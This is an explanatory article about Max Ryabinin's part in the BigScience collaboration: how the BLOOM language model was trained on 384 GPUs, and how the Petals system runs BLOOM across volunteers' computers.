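# Max Ryabinin's work in BigScience and on the BLOOM language model

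## What BigScience was and what Ryabinin did in it

Max Ryabinin is a machine-learning researcher who works on making large neural networks cheaper to train and run. In 2021 and 2022, while at Yandex Research, part of the internet company Yandex, he co-chaired the Engineering and Scaling working group of BigScience, an open research collaboration. BigScience built BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters that covers 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages, and released it in July 2022 for anyone to download. Ryabinin is one of about 390 people who wrote the paper on the model. He also helped create Petals, software for running BLOOM on computers pooled over the internet.

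Ryabinin's personal role is harder to document than those facts, because hundreds of people contributed to BLOOM and mostly wrote about their work as groups.

### Large language models in 2021

A language model estimates which piece of text is likely to come next. The French national research organisation, in CNRS's *Release of largest trained open-science multilingual language model ever*, likened the task to that of a predictive keyboard. The unit of prediction is the token, which may be a word, part of a word or a single character. Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *BLOOM*, write the probability of a whole text as a product of such predictions. For a text of three tokens this gives:

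p(the cat sat) = p(the) × p(cat | the) × p(sat | the cat)

The vertical bar means "given". To write new text, the program picks a likely next token, adds it to the end and repeats.

A neural network produces the estimates by combining the incoming text with a very large set of stored numbers, called parameters or weights. Training means finding good values for them. A computer runs the network on real text, compares each prediction with the token that follows, and adjusts the parameters to make that token slightly more probable. Most of this is multiplication of large tables of numbers. GPUs, chips originally used to draw computer graphics, suit the job because they do thousands of calculations at once.

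Language models tend to get better as they get larger, so by 2021 well-funded laboratories were training models with more than 100 billion parameters. Few others had the computing power to do the same. In a planning document for its working groups, BigScience expected to need several million GPU hours. A single GPU running continuously would take about 114 years to provide one million. Projects of this size therefore use hundreds of GPUs together for months, which requires a supercomputer or the money to rent one.

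Besides cost, researchers faced a lack of access. Even those who only wanted to study a finished model usually could not obtain one, since most developers kept the weights private. A researcher who sends text to a company's service sees the replies but cannot examine the model's internals, alter it or be sure that it will be the same next month. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, though the licence may restrict their use and the training data may remain private. Hugging Face complained in its release announcement, *Introducing The World's Largest Open Multilingual Language Model* (2022), that universities, nonprofits and small firms had trouble creating, studying or even using large models because only a few industrial laboratories had full access.

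Le Scao and colleagues write that, before BigScience, the research collective EleutherAI was the only non-corporate developer of large language models outside China. They add that most large models had been trained mainly on English text, with notable exceptions in Chinese and Korean. They were describing their own project and had some reason to stress the gap it filled, but their claim about EleutherAI is specific enough to check.

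### A grant, a company and thirty working groups

In *BigScience*, Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues (2022), who took part in the project, trace it to conversations in late 2020 and early 2021 between Thomas Wolf, Stéphane Requena and Pierre-François Lavallée. Wolf came from Hugging Face, a company that distributes machine-learning models and software. Requena worked at GENCI, the public body that had the French national supercomputer Jean Zay built, and Lavallée at IDRIS, the centre that operates it. The three began by asking what a machine like Jean Zay, which had close to 2,700 GPUs, could offer AI research, and soon settled on training a language model of around 100 billion parameters. They objected that companies trained existing models in private, without oversight from other researchers or from the people the technology might hurt.

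GENCI awarded the project a grant of computing time. Hugging Face and French researchers in language processing were the founding members. Beyond Wolf's part in the first talks, the company hosted most of the discussions on its own messaging system, stored the project's files throughout, and supplied computing power for development and for part of the training of smaller BLOOM models. The main training run took place on the public machine.

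BigScience started in January 2021 and held its launch event that May. BLOOM's final training run began on 11 March 2022 and lasted 117 days, until 6 July, according to Future Timeline's *An open-access, multilingual AI* (2022). BigScience released the model on 12 July. The BLOOM paper appeared in November 2022, and a journal published a version of it in 2024.

More than 1,200 people registered, including linguists, lawyers, philosophers and anthropologists as well as computer scientists. The figure measures interest better than work done, because BigScience made every newcomer an "advisor" by default, and advisors only had to read a fortnightly newsletter and offer feedback. According to Le Scao and colleagues, hundreds of people contributed directly to something the project released.

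The same distinction may explain a disagreement over countries. Yandex Research counts more than 1,000 researchers from 70 countries, whereas Le Scao and colleagues give 38 countries. Akiki and colleagues explain that the lower number covers the countries of residence of 308 participants for whom they could trace at least one contribution. Yandex does not explain how it reached 70, so 38 is the better figure for people known to have contributed. The training text was 341 billion tokens, not 341 billion words as Yandex writes. Many tokens are fragments of words, so the number of words is smaller.

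BigScience was proposed with ten working groups and grew to thirty as people with other interests joined. Some groups collected and cleaned text, some chose the model's design, and others tested it or worked on law, ethics and the carbon footprint. Each group had one or more chairs, and the chairs of the different groups met in regular calls. Participants tried to reach decisions by consensus and in writing, partly because they were spread across every continent. Much of the technical argument took place on GitHub, a website where programmers share and review code.

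The groups had to work in parallel because the supercomputer would be free only at certain times, which set a deadline for the training text. Normally, they would have settled how to govern the data before looking for sources, and found the sources before preparing the text. Akiki and colleagues concede that doing these jobs in parallel went better in some areas than in others. Engineering came last in the sequence. One entry on the modelling group's task list is coordinating with the dataset and engineering groups and "training the beast".

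### The chairmanship

On his personal website, Ryabinin describes himself as "the chair" of Engineering and Scaling in 2021–2022, but "co-chair" is more exact. BigScience's planning document lists three chairs: Ryabinin, Minjia Zhang and someone who used the nickname Yozh. A BigScience web page lists only Yozh and Ryabinin. Neither is dated, but the web page is probably older, because the 55 members it lists, including Zhang, are also the first 55 of the 82 in the planning document, in the same order. So Ryabinin seems to have been one of two chairs at first and one of three later.

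The group worked on the technical difficulties of training on several hundred GPUs and on making the best use of a large but finite computing budget. A separate BigScience group, Architecture and Scaling, chaired by Julien Launay and Iz Beltagy, compared possible designs and sizes for the model. That group published its findings in *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (Le Scao, Wang and colleagues, 2022), which Ryabinin did not co-author.

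BigScience expected chairs to coordinate their group's work, organise its decisions, write regular summaries for the rest of the project, attend the meetings of all chairs, maintain the introductory material for newcomers, and see that members followed the code of conduct. If nobody else in a group was active, the chairs had to do enough of the work themselves to produce a basic version of the result. A chair could therefore be mostly an organiser or mostly an engineer. Engineering and Scaling had 82 names on its list, so its chairs probably weren't left to do the work alone, and coordination was more likely the core of their job. The document does not describe how the three chairs divided the job.

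The title of chair is some evidence of involvement. People usually put themselves forward, but sitting chairs had a say on additional ones, the organisers could put a disputed choice to a vote, and Wolf in particular might ask a chair to step down if they weren't involved enough for the role. Ordinary members simply suggested adding their own names, with no check beyond the project's general entry rules. Ryabinin is also listed in three other groups: Data Sourcing and Representativeness, Data Tooling, and the general modelling group. Those listings show little beyond his interests in the project's early months.

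### The credit in the paper

The BLOOM paper (Le Scao et al.) lists some 390 authors in ten categories by the kind of work they did, and many people appear in several. Nearly all the categories are alphabetical by first name, and in those a person's position doesn't indicate how much they contributed.

Ryabinin is listed in only one category, Engineering, with 27 others. It covers people who contributed to the code and infrastructure for training BLOOM on Jean Zay. He is not listed under Dataset or Architecture and Objective, although he belonged to the data and modelling groups.

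The Engineering category differs from the working group's membership list. Of its 28 names, 17 are among the 82 in the planning document and 11 are not, while most of the group's members received no Engineering credit (Yozh may have, under a legal name). Somebody evidently looked at contributions when assigning the credit, which makes it better evidence of actual work than the membership list. But the credit is very broad, since Requena and Lavallée, who took part in the founding talks about the supercomputer, hold the same one as the people who wrote training software.

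Another category, Major Contributors, has 35 names. It is for people "without whom BLOOM would not have happened" or who spent more than 20% of their time on BigScience. Five of the 28 engineers are in it: Teven Le Scao, Thomas Wang, Stas Bekman, Niklas Muennighoff and Olatunji Ruwase. Ryabinin and his co-chair Zhang are not. Since either condition was enough, Ryabinin was probably judged to have met neither.

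The list is informative but coarse. Someone who gave BigScience 15% of their time over a year and a half would have put in nearly three months of full-time work and could still have been left off it. The categories also do not distinguish a person who solved one hard problem from one who answered a hundred small questions. Le Scao and colleagues refer readers to specialised papers cited under the categories for more detail, but they cite none under Engineering. The BLOOM paper therefore records that Ryabinin contributed to the code or infrastructure for the training run, but does not record how much.

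Yandex Research's account names no individual researchers, so it doesn't help narrow down what Ryabinin did. Yandex Research reports that "we" ran preliminary experiments to find out why training might become unstable, but "we" could mean its own staff or BigScience as a whole. The experiments fit his group's remit well, but crediting them to Ryabinin would be guesswork.

Ryabinin's chairmanship and Engineering credit also don't show whether he had direct access to the supercomputer. BigScience warned on the group's page that joining Engineering and Scaling did not bring such access, because France placed strict national restrictions on who could use the machine. Members without access could still take part in the technical discussions, and people can write or review training code without an account on the computer that will run it.

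Ryabinin completed a doctorate on decentralised deep learning at HSE University in July 2023 and later joined Together AI, a company that sells cloud computing for AI, as a distinguished research scientist. He is now its vice president of model shaping. Together AI's *About us* and AI Engineer's 2026 speaker profile, *Max Ryabinin*, both list this title, but his personal website still has the earlier one.

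## Training BLOOM on 384 GPUs

BLOOM was far too large for a single GPU, so the engineers had to split it across hundreds and keep them working together for months. They recorded what went wrong in detail in public logs, but seldom named the person who fixed it.

### Fitting the model into memory

A GPU works quickly only on numbers in its own memory. BigScience used NVIDIA A100 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each. Running a finished model mainly requires its weights, but training requires several more numbers for every weight. *Train 8*, BigScience's specification for an earlier trial model, counts 18 bytes per parameter. For BLOOM's 176 billion parameters that comes to:

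| What the GPUs store | Bytes per parameter | Total for BLOOM |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in 32-bit precision | 4 | 705 GB |
| A 16-bit copy of the weights, for calculation | 2 | 352 GB |
| Gradients | 4 | 705 GB |
| Optimizer states | 8 | 1,410 GB |
| Total | 18 | 3,172 GB |

A gradient measures how the prediction error would change if a weight increased slightly. The optimizer adjusts the weights and keeps two running averages for each one, so that a single unusual batch of text doesn't change that weight too much.

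These 3.2 terabytes alone would fill 40 GPUs. Processing the text takes more memory, because each layer produces intermediate results (activations) that the computer reuses to calculate the gradients. BigScience saved memory by discarding most activations and recomputing them later.

The engineers divided the model using their own version of Megatron-DeepSpeed, which combines software from NVIDIA and Microsoft. It splits the work in three ways at once.

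Tensor parallelism splits the tables of weights inside each layer. As Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training* explains, much of a layer's work is multiplying an input by such a table. If four GPUs each hold a quarter of the table's columns, each can compute a quarter of the result alone. The software splits the next table by rows, so each GPU can continue with the quarter it already has, and the four only need to add up their results afterwards. They do this twice per layer when predicting and twice more when computing gradients, which requires very fast connections between them. Groups of four were small enough to fit inside one node, a machine with eight GPUs.

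Pipeline parallelism divides a model's layers into stages that run on different GPUs. BLOOM has 70 Transformer blocks, its main layers, with an embedding at the start that converts tokens into numbers and one at the end that converts numbers back into tokens. BigScience's *tr11 176B ML*, the specification for the final run, divides these layers into 12 stages. BLOOM's vocabulary of about 250,000 tokens makes each embedding larger than a block (7.2 gigabytes compared with 4.9), so the engineers counted each one as a block. This gave them 72 units, six per stage. Without this adjustment, the first and last stages used much more memory than the rest, and training was slower.

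A pipeline also wastes time when it isn't full, because the last stage has nothing to do until the first eleven have finished. The engineers therefore split each batch of text into small pieces, so that the stages could work on different pieces at the same time. At full size, a training step used 2,048 sequences of 2,048 tokens, and each copy of the model processed 256 of them, two at a time. With 128 pieces passing through 12 stages, a simple pipeline would be idle about 8% of the time. With a batch of 16 sequences, each copy had a single piece to work on, and BigScience measured a training speed about a twentieth of what it later reached. It had planned to start with batches that small, but started with 192 sequences instead.

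Each copy of the model took up 48 GPUs, with four GPUs for each of its 12 stages. BigScience ran eight copies, for a total of 384 GPUs. In this arrangement, called data parallelism, each copy processed different text, and the copies combined their gradients at the end of every step so that all eight made the same adjustment.

Eight copies of the model would normally store everything eight times. The Zero Redundancy Optimizer (ZeRO), part of DeepSpeed, reduces this duplication by storing only one eighth of the optimizer states in each copy. Without ZeRO, 18 bytes per parameter, spread over the 48 GPUs that hold each copy, would occupy 66 gigabytes per GPU. ZeRO cuts the optimizer states from eight bytes per parameter to one, which lowers this to about 40 gigabytes. BigScience (2022) reports 60 gigabytes in use per GPU on its project page, and activations and temporary storage presumably account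 for the difference.

ZeRO can also divide up the gradients and the weights, which saves more memory but requires more communication. The three-way split did better in the team's tests. After the run, Hugging Face said the alternative had since improved so much that the team might choose it if it were starting again.

### The trial that failed

BigScience first attempted a model of this size in the autumn of 2021, on older V100 GPUs, and did not intend to finish training it. According to *Train 8*, the engineers wanted to run into instabilities early, while the features for the main run were still in development. They gave the 104-billion-parameter model only 32 very wide layers, a shape they expected to cause trouble. One copy of the model took 128 GPUs with 32 gigabytes of memory each. BigScience's *tr8-104B-logs* (2021) has entries from September to November of that year.

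Engineers monitor a training run by its loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. The loss should fall quickly at first and then slowly, but in the trial it spiked repeatedly. Sometimes it took 2,000 steps to recover, but more often it diverged, meaning it never recovered.

The team tried many remedies. It went back to a saved state and skipped the text just before a jump. It also changed the random seed, made smaller adjustments to the weights, and started with shorter sequences. Corby Rosset suggested a safer way to calculate attention, the step in which the model relates tokens to one another. The new version shrank the numbers before multiplying them, so the products stayed smaller. Le Scao and colleagues report that they also tried different values for several optimizer settings but did not find that this improved stability.

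Two changes helped more. One was to narrow the spread of the random weights that training starts from. The software's default of 0.02 was much too wide, and *Avoiding, Recovering From and Understanding Instabilities* recounts that the trial could not get past its first few thousand steps until the team discovered this. For BLOOM, BigScience used 0.0048, from the formula √(1/(3h)), where h is the layer width, 14,336.

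The second was an extra normalisation straight after the embedding, which rescales the numbers for each token before they reach the first block. The idea came from Tim Dettmers and colleagues' software library, bitsandbytes. It made training much steadier, but Le Scao and colleagues found that it weakened zero-shot performance, which is how well the model does tasks without worked examples. They kept it in BLOOM anyway because their grant of computer time was fixed, and a slightly weaker model was a better risk than a run that might fail halfway.

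Even so, the trial never became stable, and Hugging Face calls it "a complete failure".

### Why the number format mattered

The trial did most of its arithmetic in float16, a format that stores each number in 16 bits, with five for the range and ten for the digits. The largest possible value is 65,504, so 256 × 256 = 65,536 overflows. A result that overflows becomes infinity, and any sum that includes it is infinite or undefined, so one overflow can spoil the gradients for the whole model.

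Bfloat16 also takes 16 bits but divides them differently. The Kempner Institute's *Characterization and Mitigation of Training Instabilities in Microscaling Formats* gives its layout as eight bits for range, seven for digits and one for the sign. It covers the same range as a 32-bit number, up to about 3 × 10³⁸, but with less precision, so 257 is rounded to 256.

Training tolerates this kind of error well because each step is based on a sample of text and only points roughly in the right direction anyway. Later steps can correct a small extra shift from rounding, but they can't correct a value that has become infinite.

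Precision matters where small amounts add up. Just above 1, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.008 apart, so adding 0.001 to a weight of 1 changes nothing, even if repeated a thousand times. The optimizer therefore updates the 32-bit weights and makes a new 16-bit copy for each step. The software also uses 32 bits to add up the gradients from the 128 pieces of a batch. Olatunji Ruwase wrote BLOOM's program for this, the BF16Optimizer, after the team learned it would get A100 GPUs, which support bfloat16.

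BLOOM's loss then fell almost without interruption, spiking only once. *Understanding Training Loss Patterns*, a later guide written from inside the project, says the loss took 200 steps to recover.

It's hard to tell how much bfloat16 contributed to BLOOM's success. Le Scao and colleagues write that it solved the problem, and they cite other groups that blamed float16 for similar trouble. But BigScience had changed several things at once. *Understanding Training Loss Patterns* suggests that the trial's two main obstacles were probably float16 and training text with a lot of garbage in it, and it credits BLOOM's success to cleaner data, the extra normalisation and the new format. BLOOM also had more layers than the trial model, and they were narrower. Only a run that changed nothing but the number format could isolate its effect. Le Scao and colleagues concede that bfloat16 may have made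 the normalisation unnecessary, in which case BLOOM lost some zero-shot performance unnecessarily.

### Keeping the machines running

According to Hugging Face, the two months before training started were the hardest. The A100 GPUs became available at the last moment, and the BF16Optimizer was new and had bugs. Some faults appeared only when all 48 nodes ran together. For example, the software kept freezing until the engineers made it launch operations on the GPUs one at a time and split the optimizer's work into smaller groups.

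After that, the main problem was broken hardware. One or two GPUs failed each week. BigScience kept four spare nodes, with 32 GPUs in total, so that training could resume while the supercomputer's staff made repairs. It also saved the training state every 100 steps, or about every three hours, so a crash lost an hour and a half of work on average.

Over 117 days, this failure rate implies 17 to 33 crashes and 25 to 50 hours of lost work, or 1–2% of the run. The actual loss was probably a little higher, because BigScience at first saved a checkpoint only every 250 steps, or about every eight hours at full batch size. It reconsidered that interval after losing several hours of work in a crash. Saving took 40 seconds, but each full checkpoint occupied 2.3 terabytes, so someone had to keep deleting old ones.

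A bug in the data loader and a lack of disk space also caused several stoppages of 5–10 hours. Five such stoppages would add 25 to 50 hours of downtime.

The failure rate was ordinary. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* estimates that an H100, the successor to the A100, fails about once in 50,000 hours. At that rate, 384 GPUs would have 1.3 failures a week, and 16,384 GPUs would have one every three hours. BigScience saved its work only every three hours, so BLOOM's routine would not suit a much larger cluster.

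People had to watch the run around the clock. Team members in Europe and on Canada's west coast covered for each other, usually with one person on duty. Only the person who had started a job on the supercomputer could stop it, so the engineers added a "kill switch". Before every step, the training program checked for a particular file and shut down if it found one. If training was neither running nor queued, an automatic message went out with instructions to alert the Engineering working group.

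### Checking the run time

The published figures allow a rough check. Training takes about eight operations per parameter for each token: a multiplication and an addition to run the model, about four operations to compute the gradients, and two more to recompute the discarded activations. BigScience confirms that it recomputed activations and counted all eight operations when it measured speed.

BLOOM read 366 billion tokens, including 25 billion that it had already seen. The fastest configuration reached 156 teraFLOPs per GPU, or 156 trillion operations a second. So:

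8 × (176 × 10⁹) × (366 × 10⁹) ≈ 5.15 × 10²³ operations

5.15 × 10²³ ÷ (384 × 156 × 10¹²) ≈ 8.6 million seconds ≈ 100 days

The actual run took about 3.5 months. Le Scao and colleagues report 1,082,990 compute hours, or 117.5 days on 384 GPUs, so the total evidently includes stoppages. Late in the run, the public log shows 105 seconds per step and 150 teraFLOPs. At that pace, 366 billion tokens take 106 days. Most of the gap between that and 117.5 days is easy to explain. Failures and stoppages add perhaps two to four days, and the smaller batches at the start add a few more. On 4 July BigScience also moved the run to half the number of nodes for its last two days.

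BigScience's own forecast used the same formula and gave 121 days for 450 billion tokens, but someone had typed the model's size as 167 billion parameters instead of 176 billion. With the correct size, the formula gives 127 days.

A speed of 156 teraFLOPs is half of an A100's theoretical maximum. GPUs spend much of their time fetching numbers from memory, and the engineers reduced that time by using NVIDIA's "fused kernels", small programs that carry out several operations before writing a result back. InfoQ (2022) quotes NVIDIA as saying that about 150 teraFLOPs is the highest speed these GPUs can achieve, so there was probably little left to gain.

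### The logs and Ryabinin's part

BigScience copied its training log to a public website every hour and published running notes, or "chronicles", of what the engineers tried. *Resources* (2024), a list of such logbooks, includes the chronicles alongside those for Meta's OPT-175B and the Chinese model GLM-130B. BigScience's notes are valuable partly because they cover the failed trial. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) criticizes research papers for usually showing only what worked.

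The logs contain little about Ryabinin. Ecosyste.ms, a website that tracks open software, counts 1,100 commits, or saved changes, in the Engineering and Scaling group's repository. Stas Bekman made 680 of them and Ryabinin made two. The count doesn't show what Ryabinin changed, and it leaves out advice and meetings, which may have been much of a chair's work. It covers documentation, scripts and logs, but not the main training code, which BigScience kept in a separate repository.

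Hugging Face's account also indicates that other people did most of the day-to-day work of running the training. According to the company, more than half a dozen of its full-time employees worked out how to train the model and ran the training from beginning to end. The account names six key engineers from outside the company. Ryabinin is not among them, though it also thanks the working group's volunteers collectively.

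Those volunteers contributed their time, but all 384 GPUs belonged to Jean Zay, and the nodes that trained BLOOM had no internet access. BLOOM is easy to confuse with a model trained on machines across the internet because its contributors lived all over the world, Ryabinin's doctorate was on decentralised training, and Petals later ran the model on pooled computers. Home connections would have been far too slow for the method used to train BLOOM. At 100 megabits a second, a volunteer would need almost ten minutes to send the 16-bit gradients for one forty-eighth of the model once, whereas Jean Zay completed a whole training step in under two.

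## Running BLOOM on volunteers' computers with Petals

Anyone could download BLOOM in July 2022, but few people had the hardware to run it. Its 176 billion weights take up 352 gigabytes at 16-bit precision. Holding them in GPU memory would need five of the 80-gigabyte GPUs BigScience used for training. A gaming card typically has 8 to 24 gigabytes.

A researcher with one GPU could try offloading, which keeps the weights in ordinary memory or on disk and copies them to the GPU layer by layer. But each new token has to pass through every layer, so the computer must copy the whole model again each time. Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues (2022), in *Petals*, calculated how fast this could be under ideal conditions. If each weight takes only 8 bits, BLOOM occupies 176 gigabytes, and a fast link between memory and GPU carries 256 gigabits a second:

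(176 × 8) ÷ 256 = 5.5 seconds per token

If a computer loads BLOOM's weights from memory to the GPU for each token, a reply of 100 tokens would take more than nine minutes. Many computers don't have enough memory for this and must load the weights from disk, which takes at least 22 seconds per token.

Paying a company to host the model is easier, but researchers then lose the access to its internals that open weights give them. Yandex Research's *Petals* (2023) adds that a provider may withdraw a model, which makes experiments hard to reproduce.

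Petals pools many people's GPUs to run BLOOM. Each volunteer's computer holds a few of the model's 70 Transformer blocks, and the computers process the text one after another. According to an early Petals project page, the name is a metaphor for the people who serve the parts of BLOOM.

### Ryabinin's earlier work and place among the authors

Borzunov and colleagues write that crowdsourced training inspired Petals, and they cite a 2020 paper by Ryabinin and Anton Gusev on training large networks that way. To cope with computers that join, leave or fail, they used Hivemind, a software library for decentralised training that a team called Learning@home released in 2020. They divided batches of text among servers using a technique from SWARM, a training method by Ryabinin, Tim Dettmers, Michael Diskin and Alexander Borzunov.

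Ryabinin is fourth of eight authors on the 2022 paper and one of five listed as equal contributors, along with Borzunov, Dmitry Baranchuk, Dettmers and Younes Belkada. He is second author of a longer paper on the system, *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues, 2023). These credits are much stronger evidence of a central role than being one of BLOOM's 390 names. Neither paper lists who did what, but Borzunov seems to have done more of the visible programming. Ecosyste.ms counts 115 issues and proposed code changes from Borzunov's account and eight from "mryab", which is probably Ryabinin's.

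### How Petals produces a token

Suppose a user has typed "the cat" and wants BLOOM to continue the text. The user's computer, called the client, holds only the model's embedding, which is less than 3% of the weights. The client first finds a chain of servers that together hold all 70 blocks.

The client uses the embedding to turn each token into a list of 14,336 numbers. It sends these lists to the first server, which might run them through blocks 1 to 7 and pass the results to a server with blocks 8 to 14. After block 70, the results return to the client, which converts them into probabilities and picks a token, perhaps "sat". The client then sends "sat" through the chain to get the next token.

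The user's computer doesn't need to resend earlier tokens each time the model generates a new one. To relate a new token to earlier ones, each block uses intermediate results called attention keys and values, which the servers store for as long as the session lasts. Each server therefore receives only one new list of numbers per token. At 16 bits per number, the list is about 29 kilobytes and takes about two milliseconds to send at 100 megabits a second. Petals compresses it to half that size. Home connections are fast enough for running BLOOM this way, although they would have been far too slow for the way BigScience trained it.

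When a volunteer switches off a server, its stored keys and values disappear. The client therefore keeps a copy of all the inputs each server has received. If a server drops out, the client finds one or more others with the same blocks and sends them the saved inputs, which they use to rebuild the lost keys and values. The other servers in the chain keep their stored values.

In 2023 Borzunov and colleagues tested this method on a smaller version of BLOOM, with 7.1 billion parameters, split into four stages. They made a set proportion of transfers fail and compared Petals with two simpler methods. One stores keys and values but starts the whole text again after a failure. The other stores nothing and reprocesses all the earlier tokens at every step. For texts of 1,024 tokens, the speeds in steps per second were:

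| Transfers that fail | Start again | Store nothing | Petals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5 | 0.89 | 10.7 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 11.8 | 0.89 | 10.7 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.48 | 0.89 | 7.76 |
| 1 in 100 | Unfinished after an hour | 0.89 | 2.17 |

Restarting after a failure works badly because a text of this length needs about 4,000 transfers. If one in 1,000 fails, the chance of finishing without a failure is below 2%. Petals was slower than ordinary storage when nothing failed, which Borzunov and colleagues attributed to less mature code. It was also slightly slower than storing nothing for texts of 128 tokens at the highest failure rate in the table. The four GPUs were in one machine and the failures were artificial, so the test shows that recovery works but not how often a real swarm would need it.

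### Fitting more blocks on each computer

A long chain is slower and more likely to break, so each server should hold as many blocks as possible. Petals accepts GPUs with as little as 8 gigabytes of memory. If every server had only that much, BLOOM's 352 gigabytes of weights would require 44 servers. Storing the weights in 8 bits instead of 16, a form of quantization, cuts this to 22.

Dettmers, Belkada and others had developed the method, which keeps the unusually large values, about 0.1% of the total, at 16 bits and converts the rest to 8 bits. Borzunov and colleagues found that it had little effect on quality. BLOOM's average score on three standard tests went from 70.1% to 70.3%, a difference that is probably noise. Generating a single text became about 5% slower on the same GPUs.

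The figures of 44 and 22 servers assume that the model divides evenly, but servers hold whole blocks. At 16 bits, a block takes 4.9 gigabytes, so an 8-gigabyte card fits only one, and the chain would need 70 servers. At 8 bits, three blocks barely fit, and the chain needs 24. So in the worst case, quantization reduces the number of servers by more than it does in the published figures.

### Choosing blocks and routes

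In Petals, each volunteer's server chooses which blocks to load, without a central computer assigning them. Each server measures how many tokens it can process per second and publishes this speed and a list of its blocks in a distributed hash table, a directory stored across the participants' computers. A new server uses the directory to find the consecutive blocks with the least capacity and loads those. The block with the least capacity limits the throughput of the whole swarm, so if only one slow computer holds block 30, extra copies of the other 69 blocks don't help.

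Servers also check periodically whether switching to different blocks would raise the swarm's total capacity. They switch only if the estimated gain is at least 20%, because switching erases the keys and values stored for their old blocks. Borzunov and colleagues simulated 206 servers that joined and left in a daily cycle, with between 15 and 110 active at a time. With this procedure, the swarm's capacity mostly stayed within 10–15% of the best possible. When servers chose their blocks at random, the swarm usually could not run the model because at least one block was missing.

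To choose a chain of servers, the client measures the network delay to nearby servers and adds the time each needs for its calculations. It then picks the chain with the lowest total time.

In *Parallax*, Tong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) call Petals a pioneering system but criticise it for making these choices without optimising the whole network, so slow computers and poor connections hold it back. The simulation only partly addresses this criticism, because it varied the servers' capacity but did not measure the delays between them. A new server in Petals chooses its blocks by capacity alone, so neighbouring blocks can end up on different continents. Their own system, also called Parallax, keeps each copy of the model within one region and favours short chains of servers.

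### Training a model that other people are using

Users may also want to adapt BLOOM to a task such as classifying reviews. Adjusting all its weights would take terabytes of GPU memory, as the original training did. Petals instead supports methods that leave the original weights unchanged and train a small number of new ones.

In soft prompt tuning, for example, the client adds trainable lists of numbers in front of the text, as if they were extra tokens. Sixteen of these lists contain only about 229,000 numbers. The client sends the lists and the text through the chain of servers and compares the model's answer with the correct one. The servers then pass the error signal back in reverse order, and the client uses the resulting gradients to adjust its lists. The servers calculate gradients but never change the blocks they hold, so several people can train for different tasks on the same servers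 without interfering with each other.

Petals was usable for training but slow. Borzunov and colleagues measured speeds that imply one training step on eight 128-token texts would take about 23 seconds on three A100 servers with fast connections.

### Testing the claim of a tenfold gain

The most realistic of several 2022 tests of BLOOM used 14 servers that belonged to individuals and university laboratories in Europe and North America. The servers had a mixture of GPUs and connections of 100 to 1,000 megabits a second. The offloading figures are theoretical maximums.

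| Setup | Generating one text (steps per second) | Reading 64 texts at once (tokens per second) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 servers, 100 Mbit/s, delay under 5 ms | 1.66 | 182.0 |
| 3 servers, 100 Mbit/s, delay 100 ms | 1.23 | 112.2 |
| 12 virtual servers, 100 Mbit/s, delay under 5 ms | 1.24 | 66.6 |
| 12 virtual servers, 100 Mbit/s, delay 100 ms | 0.57 | 44.3 |
| 14 real servers | 0.83 | 179.4 |
| Offloading, one A100 | 0.18 | 170.3 |
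| Offloading, three A100s | 0.09 | 325.1 |

The 14 real servers needed 1.2 seconds per token, or two minutes for a reply of 100 tokens. Borzunov and colleagues consider about one step per second enough for many interactive uses. Most people read faster than that, but two minutes was a large improvement on nine.

Petals is advertised on its package page as "up to 10x faster than offloading". The speeds in the table, 0.83 for Petals and 0.18 for offloading, make it 4.6 times as fast. If two GPUs share a connection to memory, each copies weights at half the speed, and Petals is then about nine times as fast as offloading.

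These comparisons favor offloading, since they assume an infinitely fast GPU and no delays. In 2023 Borzunov and colleagues also timed real offloading software with its recommended settings. It ran at 0.0495 steps per second on an A100 and 0.0427 on an RTX 3090, a high-end gaming card. The 14 servers were 17 to 19 times faster, so "up to 10x" reasonably describes what most users would have gained. An expert who could tune offloading close to its limit would have gained less.

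Borzunov and colleagues also tested whether people with one GPU each do better by sharing, which is a fairer comparison than fourteen computers against one. They used ten RTX 3090 servers and ten simultaneous users. Each user got 1.17 steps per second over a fast network and 0.34 over a slow one with a 100-millisecond delay. Even the lower speed is eight times the measured speed of offloading alone, although it is less than twice offloading's theoretical limit.

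Petals loses most of its advantage with large batches. Once the computer has copied a layer to the GPU, it can use that layer on all 64 texts before loading the next. A single A100 could then nearly match the 14 servers, and three could beat every Petals setup in the tests. There would be little reason to use Petals for a job like processing 100,000 documents overnight.

Network delay affects text generation much more than bandwidth does. Raising the round-trip delay to 100 milliseconds increased the time per token from 0.60 to 0.81 seconds with three servers, and from 0.81 to 1.75 seconds with twelve, or 70–80 milliseconds for each server in the chain. At this rate, network delays alone would add over three seconds per token in a chain of 44 servers, and about half as much in a chain of 22. With ten users on ten servers, the increase was larger, at about 200 milliseconds per server, so distance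 seems to slow generation more under heavy use.

An independent trial supports the claim that ordinary users could run the model. Willison reports in *Petals*, a January 2023 blog post, that it worked "exactly as advertised" in Google Colab, an online programming service, after he downloaded 8 of BLOOM's 352 gigabytes.

### Privacy, cheating and free riding

The volunteers who hold the first blocks can work out what a user has typed from the numbers their servers receive. Borzunov and colleagues acknowledge this and advise people with sensitive data to use only servers they trust or to set up a private swarm. A private swarm can't draw on the public volunteers' computers but could suit a group of hospitals or laboratories. Yao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out that institutions can find it hard to serve models on their own machines because much of this equipment consists of clusters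 that suit batch jobs better than a service that must answer users at any time.

A server could also return false results, to mislead users or to collect a reward without doing the work. In 2022 Borzunov and colleagues suggested that servers put down a deposit and publish a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of their inputs and outputs. Anyone who caught a server cheating could claim its deposit. But a hash changes completely if a single digit differs, and different GPUs round numbers slightly differently, so two honest servers could publish different hashes for the same work. The 2023 paper proposes sending servers test requests that look like ordinary ones and banning any server that fails them. Clients could also send the same text through two separate chains and compare the answers, which doubles the computation.

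Ryabinin later worked on *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), a method for checking a model provider's output that tolerates rounding differences. The paper lists him seventh of eight authors, and the other seven worked at the company Prime Intellect. Every 32 tokens, the provider records the 128 largest values from the model's last layer and packs them into 258 bytes. To check the output, someone else runs the finished text through the same model and compares the values. This is faster than generating the text, because the model can read all the tokens at once. Rounding errors mostly affect small values, so the largest ones stay nearly the same on machines that run the model correctly.

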